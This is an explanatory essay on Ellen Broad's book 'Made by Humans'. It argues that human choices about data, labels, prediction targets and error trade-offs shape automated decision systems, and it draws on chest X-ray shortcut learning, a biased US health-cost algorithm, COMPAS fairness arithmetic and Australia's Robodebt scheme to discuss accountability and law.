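# Ellen Broad's "Made by Humans" and the human choices behind AI

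## Ellen Broad's career and the argument of the book

Ellen Broad is an Australian writer and researcher on data, artificial intelligence (AI) and their ethics. She is best known for *Made by Humans* (2018), a book for general readers about automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. A bank may use such a system to judge whether an applicant can repay a loan, or a court may use one to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Broad argues that people determine what these systems do through the data they choose and the way they design and use the software, and must therefore answer for the results.

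### From open data to cybernetics

Broad began her studies in law and English literature and came to technology through information policy, according to Integrity20's speaker profile, *Ellen Broad*. Her publisher, Melbourne University Press, notes in its own *Ellen Broad* that she ran the Australian Digital Alliance. She also managed digital projects and policy in The Hague for the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, which represents the world's libraries.

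She next worked in London, where she became head of policy at the Open Data Institute (ODI), which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. The ODI promotes open data, which anyone may use and republish. According to her speakers' bureau, Claxton Speakers, Broad also advised Liz Truss, then the UK's environment secretary, on how 35 public bodies under the environment department could publish and share their data. She and the ODI's Jeni Tennison designed a board game about open data, Datopolis.

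Much of this work involves mundane questions about who collected a data set and why, what they left out, and what others can safely do with it. Broad later asked the same questions about machine learning, and the first chapter of *Made by Humans* is titled "Provenance and purpose".

Broad moved back to Australia in 2016. At the start of 2018, the year the book was published, she was a freelance consultant and a postgraduate student in data science. Before moving to a university, she also led technical delivery of the Consumer Data Standards at Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The standards are technical rules for transferring a customer's records, at the customer's request, from a bank, energy supplier or telecommunications company to another firm. By the end of the decade, Broad had written data policy and run a team that built infrastructure for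 sharing data.

In 2019 she joined the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she was a Senior Fellow at the 3A Institute and then an associate professor at the School of Cybernetics. Genevieve Bell founded both and, according to the School, directed it from 2021 to 2023. Cybernetics is the study of how information and feedback steer systems made of people, machines and their surroundings. The last dated record of Broad as an associate professor there is the programme of the *Graduate Data Forum* (2022), an event for the Australian public service. She is not on the School's current list of research supervisors, but the list covers only staff who are available to supervise, so she may still work there.

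### The Data Ethics Canvas

In September 2017, ten months before the book came out, the ODI launched a tool based on the same idea, the Data Ethics Canvas. It is a large sheet divided into boxes of questions, which a team fills in before using data and reviews during the project. The ODI consultant Amanda Smith writes in *Testing the Data Ethics Canvas* that Broad drew up the first version as an ODI Associate and the institute's policy team then edited it. Broad based it on the Ethics Canvas, which researchers at the ADAPT Centre had adapted from a popular one-page template for business plans. ODI staff and a guest from the think tank Doteveryone then spent two hours trying the draft on their own projects, cutting it up and sticking it back together.

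The canvas appeared in the appendix to an ODI white paper on ethical concerns in data practices. Smith and Wells announced the canvas and the paper without mentioning Broad. The ODI credits her by name only for the first draft of the canvas.

Four of the questions in the ODI's *Data Ethics Canvas* (2019), a revised version, give the flavour:

- "Who could be negatively affected by this project?"
- "Was the data collected for this project or for another purpose?"
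- "Are there limitations that could influence your project's outcomes?"
- "Are appeal mechanisms reasonable and well understood?"

Each question is about something that a person on the team has decided, or has let happen without deciding. For instance, a team that borrows a data set has accepted somebody else's judgement about whom to count. The questions also apply to data that is not personal. Smith and Wells give the example of a city that does not publish the locations of bus stops in its poorer neighbourhoods. Route-finding apps then fail the people who live there, although no one has used their private information.

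The ODI deliberately limited the canvas's role. When it revised the canvas a few months after the launch, it explained in ODI's *Data Ethics Canvas* that it wanted to help people see which ethical decisions they faced, not tell them which ones to make. A team can therefore record honestly who its project will harm and still go ahead. The revision added a box for the name of the person responsible for completing the canvas and keeping it up to date. This falls short of full accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to justify a decision, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

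Broad had already raised this gap between asking and answering in January 2018. She wrote *Australia, we urgently need to talk about data ethics* (Broad, 2018) for the Ethics Centre, a Sydney non-profit, in response to Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme. The article discussed *Weapons of Math Destruction* by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former financial analyst. O'Neil had described how a bad statistical model becomes dangerous once an organisation uses it on a mass scale, the people it affects cannot easily question it, and it damages their lives. Broad agreed but complained that O'Neil said little about how to manage such models once they exist.

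Broad proposed her own set of questions at two levels. Some cover compliance, such as whether the project is legal and whether people can appeal. Others cover whether the people who most need an appeal can actually use it, what margin of error is acceptable, and for which topics the model would be inappropriate. For example, an agency may offer a lawful appeal process that an elderly, ill or barely literate person has no realistic chance of completing. Broad argued that a model can be both legal and transparent and still do harm that its makers know about.

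### What the book argues

Melbourne University Press published the 277-page *Made by Humans* on 30 July 2018. The book has three parts. "Humans as Data" covers what happens when organisations turn people into records, "Humans as Designers" covers the programmers and users of the software, and "Making Humans Accountable" covers law and government.

The first part opens by attacking the idea of raw data. Broad uses the six-word story often attributed to Hemingway, an advertisement for unworn baby shoes. Most readers infer that a baby has died. Broad imagines an investigator who tries to confirm this by searching the seller's rubbish. The investigator takes a pile of wine bottles as evidence of grief but overlooks the empty tin of baby formula next to them. In fact, the shoes did not fit. On this view, more data can reinforce a wrong guess as easily as correct it, because somebody has to decide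 which items count.

A less fanciful example comes from Broad's own work in Britain, where she helped government statisticians anonymise nearly thirty years of household food diaries from the National Food Survey. The statisticians had carefully designed the survey so that the households represented the whole country and answered the same questions at the same time of year, but their assumptions still affected it. The survey had no questions about alcohol until the early 1990s, possibly because its designers expected housewives to fill in the diaries and not to know what their husbands drank.

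Broad then asks what would happen if a government replaced the survey with supermarket loyalty-card records. These are cheap and plentiful, but they cover only cardholders, and they record what people buy, which may be served at a party, given to a neighbour or thrown away. Purchases would be a proxy for eating, an easily measured substitute for what one wants to know. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, went wrong in a similar way. Early results suggested it could run up to two weeks ahead of conventional tracking. By Broad's account, its predictions were out by 140 per cent at the peak of the 2013 US flu season, and Google later closed it.

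In the second part, Broad turns to the people who build the systems and asks how open, fair and intelligible their work is. *Book Review*, published by AACE, an association for computing in education, highlights two of her themes: practitioners' choices of input data and model type, and users' "blind reliance" on a computer's output. The final part is about governments, which write the rules for automation and also automate their own services.

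Broad makes two claims. The first is that human choices shape what an automated system does, and the second is that identifiable people should answer for the outcome. Someone could fully accept the first claim and still doubt that anyone in particular is responsible, because dozens of people at several organisations may each have made one small and defensible choice. Broad needs an argument about institutions to get from the first claim to the second, and she looks for one in the third part of the book.

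The book's scope also affects how well it has aged. Broad wrote it in 2017 and 2018, several years before general-purpose chatbots, and her typical case is a system with a single job, such as scoring defendants or reading X-rays. Her argument also covers simple automation that follows fixed rules, as well as machine learning. She later criticized the breadth of the word "AI" in a 2022 essay on regulation.

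### How a system learns from labelled examples

Much of Broad's case depends on how machine learning works, which her opening example of chest X-rays illustrates well. Suppose a hospital wants software that detects pneumothorax, air in the space around the lung that can make the lung collapse. The developers collect thousands of X-rays and label each with the correct answer, pneumothorax or no pneumothorax, rather than writing a rule for what the condition looks like. These labeled X-rays are the training data.

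The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. These values are arbitrary at first, so the model's scores are worthless. During training, a program runs an X-ray through the formula and gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. It compares the score with the label, which counts as 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and shifts all the values slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this for every image, usually many times. The developers then test the model on labelled images they had kept out of the training.

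Somebody must also choose the score at which the software raises an alarm. With a low threshold, it will miss few sick patients but flag many healthy people as ill (false positives). A high threshold has the opposite effect. The training procedure cannot determine which error is worse, because that depends on what happens to the patients afterwards.

Training rewards any pattern in the images that helps to reproduce the labels, whether or not it is a sign of the disease. Broad describes how, in December 2017, Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist and machine-learning researcher in Adelaide, examined a public collection of more than 100,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. In one random sample of 18 images labelled as showing a collapsed section of lung, seven had the wrong label. He also noticed that images labelled as pneumothorax contained chest drains, the tubes that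 doctors insert to treat it. A model could therefore score well by detecting the tube, even on the held-back test images, since they come from the same collection. It would then fail on a new patient who has no tube because nobody has diagnosed the problem yet.

The example supports Broad's thesis but also complicates it. People chose the images, labels, test and threshold, but nobody chose to have the software look for tubes. If the developers are responsible for that failure, it must be because they could have found it by checking, as a radiologist with the right training did, not because they intended it. Responsibility therefore depends partly on what checks one can reasonably expect from a developer.

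The language models behind today's chatbots first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text. No one has to label this text by hand, because the next word is already there. Developers still choose the text, and they generally go on to train the model on examples or ratings of good answers.

### Reception

The economist John Quiggin (2018) reviewed the book alongside two others in *Will a robot take your job?*, published in the Australian magazine Inside Story. He called it "an excellent analysis" and credited Broad with noticing a change he had missed in the meaning of the word "algorithm". For centuries it meant a well-defined procedure with a verifiable result, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Now people apply it to statistical predictions, such as whether a convicted person will reoffend, which social scientists would until recently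 have called models.

Over decades, statisticians learned to distrust their models and to recognise the standard ways they fail, such as mistaking correlation for cause or leaving out a crucial variable. In Quiggin's reading, Broad's cases show AI developers repeating these mistakes under a new name that suggests mathematical certainty. He was persuaded by her argument that AI can obscure human agency without replacing it. His own conclusion was more political than a call for better design. He argued that, as things stand, a wealthy few will make the choices, and that only a more equal society would change that.

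David Scarratt (2019), writing in *Book Review*, was more reserved. He recommended the book as a down-to-earth introduction and valued the range of issues it covers, but was surprised by how little it referred to information and computer ethics, the academic field that had been working on these questions more theoretically. He named the Information Ethics Group at Oxford as an example and regretted that the book had no guide to further reading.

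This is a mild criticism of a book for general readers, and Scarratt conceded that theory was not Broad's aim. It is a more serious criticism of her argument about accountability. How to divide responsibility among many contributors, none of whom controls the whole, is an old problem in computer ethics, and Broad needs an answer to it to connect her two claims. Scarratt thought fairness was also hard to define in software, and Broad did address that concept in more academic work. She wrote a chapter of the collection *Good Data* with Daniel McNamara, Timothy Graham and Cheng Soon Ong on the trade-offs in algorithmic risk assessment, with domestic violence in Australia as the test case.

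## How choices about data and design shape what a system does

The makers of an automated decision system decide much of what it will do before it handles any cases. They choose what to record about people, how to label the examples, what to predict and which errors to tolerate. A poor choice of records or labels can make the system unfair much earlier in development, although arguments about fairness usually concern the errors.

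### What to record

The British government began the National Food Survey, which Broad contrasts with supermarket loyalty cards, during the Second World War to monitor rations and health. Broad notes that its statisticians tended to add a question only after a habit had become common. They first asked about microwaves in the late 1980s and about eating out in the mid-1990s. Anyone who used the survey's diaries to date the rise of restaurant meals might therefore find only when the statisticians started asking about them.

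Later users can at least trace these gaps, because the designers chose each question for a purpose and there is a record of when it appeared. Loyalty-card records are a by-product of selling groceries, and the shop has little reason to find out who lacks a card or who ate the food. Broad describes a general shift from collecting data for one question to reusing it for many. She sees benefits in this shift as well as losses. Reuse made much of the recent experimentation in machine learning possible, and surveys have their own errors because people lie, misremember and misunderstand. Loyalty-card records would be the better source for a question about what supermarkets sell.

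The failed Google Flu Trends made a similar substitution, using searches rather than purchases to estimate flu cases. Healthy people also look up flu, so a search doesn't show that somebody is sick.

People are sometimes missing from a data set for reasons that bear directly on the decision. In *Taking responsibility for our creations*, Broad gave the podcast host Gaffney (2021) the hypothetical example of a hospital that trains a system on past surgery patients to predict who needs heart surgery. Those records leave out people who could not afford treatment, spoke little English or had doctors who dismissed their symptoms. The system would learn to look for patients like those who already get surgery, and adding more records of the same kind would not correct it.

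### How to label

Labels on medical images also depend on how they were produced, though they look more objective than survey answers. ChestXray14 is the collection of 112,120 chest X-rays in which the radiologist Oakden-Rayner found wrong labels and telltale chest drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) explains that most of the labels were extracted by software from radiologists' written reports, not assigned by people looking at the images.

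A radiologist writes a report to help with one patient's care and often knows more than the image shows. In Broad's account, Oakden-Rayner pointed out that a report may mention a condition doctors have already diagnosed by other means. Doctors more commonly diagnose fibrosis, a thickening of the lung tissue, from a CT scan. They seldom diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray alone, because it can look the same as a partly collapsed lung. A label taken from such a report can therefore correctly describe a condition that cannot be identified from the image alone.

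Oakden-Rayner also looked at 130 random images for each disease in the collection. For some conditions the labels were much less accurate than the US National Institutes of Health had reported.

Radiologists also leave things out of their reports. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". While 92 per cent of fractures were labelled abnormal, only 60 per cent of cases of degenerative joint disease were. They suspected that radiologists often leave out findings that make no difference to the patient's care.

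In the original 2017 post, it was only a fear that a model might detect the chest drain instead of the disease, but the 2019 study measured the problem. The team took an existing model that reproduced a well-known published result on ChestXray14, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent of them.

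The researchers compared the two groups using AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. The good overall score therefore mostly reflected success with patients who no longer needed the diagnosis. A patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually out of danger, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

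Broad writes that a computer scientist without a background in radiology would never notice the wrong labels. She may be right about noticing the problem first, but testing for it turned out to need less expertise, so a developer who has heard of it has little excuse for not checking. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a simple program that groups together images the model treats as similar, without giving it any information about drains. In the group with the most errors, 17 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 84 per cent in the group with the fewest. The same method did not work on the bone X-rays. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students who had never worked with medical images learned to recognise drains and labelled images until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

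Researchers still have to work around these labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

### Medical AI with and without a doctor

In her 2021 interview with Gaffney, Broad concluded from the X-rays that medical AI was valuable as one tool among several. She could not think of a machine that performed at a doctor's level alone. However, US regulators had authorised a system to work without a doctor a few months before her book came out.

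The system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The research team included staff of the manufacturer. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Among the 819 people with fully analysable results, the software caught about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91 per cent of the others. In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly caught 33, 34 and 73 per cent by the same grading standard.

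IDx-DR's designers built separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors look for, such as bleeding, and trained another model to combine the results. This design may have protected the system from an equivalent of the chest-drain problem. However, the system did not flag six of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because its designers had not built it to find that disease.

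Broad's remark is still true in a weaker form. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the software identifies patients who should see a specialist and does not give a final diagnosis. The article also notes that the manufacturer accepts liability for the software, which is rare.

Two large trials reported in 2026 kept doctors involved but had very different results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

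Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and gave no more false alarms. The researchers' main measure was the number of cancers found between screening rounds, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to establish that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent.

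The word "assisting" understates the software's role, since it decided which mammograms a second doctor would read. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not contradict the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers studies up to 2025 and finds no support for replacing the radiologist altogether.

The other trial used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue at five English hospital trusts. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it, says radiologists finished their reports in a median of 34 hours instead of 47. Yet the wait for a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly, at 44 days with the AI and 46 without. The delays came later, in scans, appointments and meetings. In 53 cancer cases, the software flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. Those patients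 waited a median of 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something. Keeping a doctor in charge did not help those 53 people, and the hospitals had no procedure for arranging a quick scan when the software flagged an X-ray.

### What to predict

A system can predict the wrong thing even when its records are complete and its labels are correct. US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex conditions who would benefit from extra help, and this type of software affects millions of people. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The program selected patients for additional care, though Broad later described it to Gaffney as a system for emergency triage.

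The software predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the health systems took a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Cost is convenient because billing departments already record it in a single unit, and sick people tend to cost more, but it understates need when they cannot get care. For example, one patient might see several specialists and cost $12,000 a year, while another with the same illnesses struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the first patient's need well above the second's.

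Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which the software was not predicting. They could not have found it by testing the scores against billing records, and a more accurate forecast of cost would not have solved the problem. The manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The company worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. On one measure, this cut the bias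 by more than four-fifths.

Few cases support Broad's first claim so directly, because the system favoured different patients when people changed the target. The result fits less well with another remark she made to Gaffney, that people are slowly getting over the idea of fixing such biases technically, since a technical change removed most of this one. That change did not address the unequal access to care that had made cost misleading.

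### Which errors to accept

Broad's best-known example of a contested score is the kind that predicts whether someone convicted of a crime will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, one such score used in US courts. According to Quiggin, it over-predicted reoffending by Black people relative to white people.

When Quiggin posted part of his review on his blog, readers disagreed about whether the score was wrong. One suggested that it might be statistically correct and still be racist. Another replied that its predictions were incorrect, citing ProPublica's investigation. A score can look fair by one test and biased by another.

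Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. The score flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the score flags | 500 | 300 |
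| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positives as a share of those who do not reoffend | 40% | 17% |

A judge can read a flag as a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in either group. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders that the score flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The correctly flagged people make up *p* × *t* of the group, so all flagged people make up *p* × *t* / *v*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the false positives. Dividing these by the people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives:

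false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *t* × [(1 − *v*) / *v*]

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *p* can differ, and the group with the higher share of reoffenders must have the higher false positive rate. The exceptions are a score that never flags anyone wrongly and one that flags no reoffenders.

Suppose the court insists on a false positive rate of 17 per cent for group A as well. It then has two options, each fair in one sense and unfair in another. If flagged people must still have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, the score can flag only about 129 of group A's 500 reoffenders, down from 300. If it must still flag 300, it would have to become more accurate for group A, and flagged people would then have a 78 per cent chance of reoffending in group A but 60 per cent in group B.

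Better data could reduce the errors, but people would still have to decide which kind of equality matters most. As with the threshold for an X-ray alarm, that depends partly on what happens next. A false positive matters more if flagged people go to prison than if they get help finding work. The numbers in the first row may also be inaccurate, because courts have records of arrests and convictions, not of every offence, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

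### Hiring and human judgement

In hiring, it is harder even to say what a correct prediction would be. Broad's book calls software that sifts CVs or watches applicants' faces in interviews "mimicry" of existing recruitment. When Gaffney read that passage back to her, Broad explained that such software builds in employers' assumptions about how people ought to behave. Interviewers expect women to smile, for example, and everyone to make eye contact. Some neurodivergent people do not make eye contact, and many jobs do not require it. She added that employers use these tools mostly for mass recruitment, such as in supermarkets and restaurant chains, where many different kinds of people could do the work.

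Broad prefers the approach of Applied, a company founded in the UK. Its software removes identifying details from CVs, shuffles their order and lays out applicants' answers so recruiters can compare them easily. This makes a recruiter who has just read an impressive CV less likely to overrate the same person's cover letter. The software does not rank applicants, and people make the decision.

One objection is that those people are biased too. DD, a reader of Quiggin's blog, argued that Broad criticised AI researchers for naivety without offering an alternative. DD saw human judgement as just another model, an informal one that avoids the hard questions about evidence. Quiggin thought this was unfair to Broad. He replied that informal reasoning need not avoid those questions, and that the people who really avoid them are those who treat "the computer says X" as a good reason to believe X.

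His reply is sound, but it concerns how people justify a decision, not how often they get it right. Another reader, jimb2, expected a model trained on real data to beat intuition, and recalled a US study in which tired parole boards defaulted to keeping people in prison. Someone answered that a statistical model is not guaranteed to do better than careful informal reasoning. That is true, but careful reasoning is not guaranteed to do better either, and many officials do not have time for it. The eye-screening trial also showed that human experts can miss a great deal.

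Applied's design partly meets the objection, because it assumes human bias and limits what the recruiter can see. Broad concedes that it cannot remove the bias altogether, since recruiters still judge the answers and successful applicants go to work among other people. It is also hard to find out whether a recruiter or a program chooses better, because an employer almost never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. In breast screening, by contrast, a missed cancer often becomes apparent later.

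## Who answers for an automated decision

A job applicant can ask a recruiter why somebody else got the job. If a program sorted the applicants, the employer may reply that the computer decided. Broad rejects that reply, because somebody at the company chose to use the program and to act on its results.

### Delegation as a human decision

In their 2021 interview, Gaffney read Broad a report that the US Air Force had used AI algorithms in a "live operational kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Broad had not seen the report and wanted to know which steps the software had performed. She said it might only have confirmed some coordinates, in which case people would still have ordered the mission, picked the target, decided whether to fire and judged the result. She added that even if senior officers claimed to have handed everything to a machine, handing it over was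 a human decision.

That last point holds even if her guess about the Air Force is wrong. Someone who delegates a task to a machine or a colleague still has to answer for choosing a suitable delegate, checking the work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Broad worried that when an organisation announces it has "deployed AI", these duties become easy to overlook, because people hear that a machine acted and do not ask who approved it.

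The question of which people should answer for an automated decision remains open, and Broad does not want accountability to depend on each engineer's conscience. *Made by Humans* describes the tech sector as "not morally deficient", which Gaffney found hard to reconcile with the industry's recent record. Broad replied that she came from that sector and had worked with many people who wanted to improve others' lives. In her view, large technology companies do harm mainly because they pursue profit and try to meet shareholders' expectations, and nothing requires them to consider anything else.

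Good intentions do not solve this, partly because engineers draw on their own backgrounds to judge whether a system is harmful, and colleagues with different backgrounds may reach opposite answers. Even staff who agree that something is wrong face competing demands. Broad saw the same haste during the pandemic, when developers rushed out robots that took people's temperature and software meant to detect COVID-19 from a cough. She suspected such teams either did not read books like hers or agreed with them and felt they had no time. She wanted society to make certain decisions instead of leaving them to companies or their employees.

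One risk is that an engineer who knows of a fault may feel less obliged to report it if the organisation is responsible. Another is that society acts mainly through governments, which run automated systems themselves. Robodebt, for example, was run by the same government that should have restrained a careless operator.

### The Robodebt calculation

The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) explains that the program compared fortnightly payments from Centrelink, the benefits agency, with annual incomes from the tax office. The program spread each person's annual income evenly over the year to make the two comparable.

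Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and draws benefits for the second half. The program divides her income by 26 fortnights and assigns $1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
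|---|---:|---:|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim | $100 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over her 13 fortnights on benefits, the program would calculate a debt of $5,200, although Centrelink had paid her the right amount. Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but it fails for the people a benefits agency deals with, who often have casual or seasonal jobs or move between work and benefits.

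The program used no machine learning, and Broad told Gaffney that by one definition it was not AI. It had no biased training data and no model too complicated to interpret. Murray and colleagues conclude that the method was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable from the start.

Broad considered the scheme egregious because it changed who had to check the result. A mismatch between tax and benefit records can be a sensible reason to look into a case, but the department used to have to verify a debt before it sent a notice. Under Robodebt, the system could send tens of thousands of letters a week, and the recipients had to disprove the debts. Some letters concerned payments from five to ten years earlier. The woman in the example had no evidence without her old payslips. Recipients included students, single parents and people who had been homeless. Some who rang Centrelink spent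 eight hours on hold, according to Ng (2025) in *Robogovt*.

In Broad's summary, officials had "abdicated our responsibility to check that the system's working". She is right that this turned a bad estimate into harm on a huge scale, but the estimate was itself a fault. The Federal Court held in 2019 that the basis for raising the debts was irrational and therefore unlawful. An official who reviewed every letter but accepted the average as proof would have raised the same false debts.

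### Findings and compensation

According to Ng, more than 600,000 people had inflated debts. Some of those affected went without food, and some died by suicide.

A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and sending debts during the scheme's online phase, so debts based on wrong data went out without review. As Murray and colleagues recount, it also found that some ministers had failed to ask properly whether the scheme was legal, or had knowingly misled colleagues or the public. One department did not give adequate information to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, during an investigation of the scheme. The commission referred several people, whom it did not name publicly, for possible civil or criminal investigation.

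The commission wrote of "venality, incompetence and cowardice", which is much harsher than Broad's picture of decent people under competing pressures. Ng likewise attributes Robodebt to deliberate choices by politicians and public servants. Robodebt is therefore not a clear example of many small, defensible choices adding up to a disaster. Still, the institution may have contributed to the cowardice, since officials need less courage to object when objecting will not end their careers.

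In 2020 the government agreed to an initial class action settlement, worth $1.8 billion according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. Victims received about $112 million in payments in 2022, on top of refunded or cancelled debts. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered information not considered in the initial settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

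About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement money, which averages $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The law firm administering the settlement expects to pay fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

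These payments show an advantage of holding an organisation responsible. The Commonwealth could still pay years after the government that introduced Robodebt had lost office. But the money comes from taxpayers rather than the people who made the decisions, and the ministers who pay it can blame their predecessors. When the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, she attributed the harm to the "disastrous policies of the former Liberal government".

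### Australian law on automated government decisions

When Robodebt began, Australian law already made someone answerable for a computer's decisions. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which came from a 2001 bill, lets the Secretary, who heads the department, use computer programs for any decision under social security law. A program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, found 35 federal laws that let computers make decisions, most with similar wording. Parliament had passed most of these provisions with little or no debate.

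On paper, section 6A does much of what Broad asks, since no official can claim that the computer, and not the department, made the decision. However, it does not require anyone, including the Secretary, to look at the decision. Jobberns and Guihot also recall a 2004 recommendation by the Administrative Review Council, a former advisory body, that computers should make final decisions only where no discretion is involved. Following that recommendation might not have prevented Robodebt, because working out a debt is mostly arithmetic and the error was in the income figure.

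The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department sought the public's views on the framework until January 2025. In a joint statement in July 2026, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and other ministers were still promising to develop the framework.

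Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let staff override high-risk decisions and give people a fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The parliamentary tracker OPAX records no vote on it in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Three days after Chaney introduced her bill, the government introduced a separate one to stop Robodebt compensation from reducing people's benefits. Parliament passed the government's bill within a week, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

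A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator. Government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act will have to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. *Transparency in automated decision-making*, from the law firm Hamilton Locke, explains that they must list the kinds of decisions that software makes alone or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information it uses.

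This will be new for many agencies. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, when the regulator reviewed 23 of them, only 17 per cent disclosed in the information it checked that they used automated decisions, and none had published guidelines on the subject. People will still not learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that software produced a particular letter they received.

In 2021 Broad expected the government to keep automating but thought it could no longer leave citizens to challenge mass errors alone. That now looks too hopeful, since in October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the government had administered its aged-care assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors could not change the software's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government expects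 to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. Patricia Sparrow, head of the Council on the Ageing, told The Medical Republic in *No more Robodebt* that older people had carried the risk for nearly a year.

An override would help in aged care, where the assessor has met the person and can see that the result is wrong. It would have helped less in Robodebt if officials had kept trusting averages. *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, comes closer to Broad's diagnosis. It proposes a law under which people would not be responsible for errors that an automated system materially caused. Agencies would have to look for such errors and tell the people affected. Any new law that lets a computer decide would also have to state which humans are ultimately responsible.

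### Opie, the robot at Ngukurr

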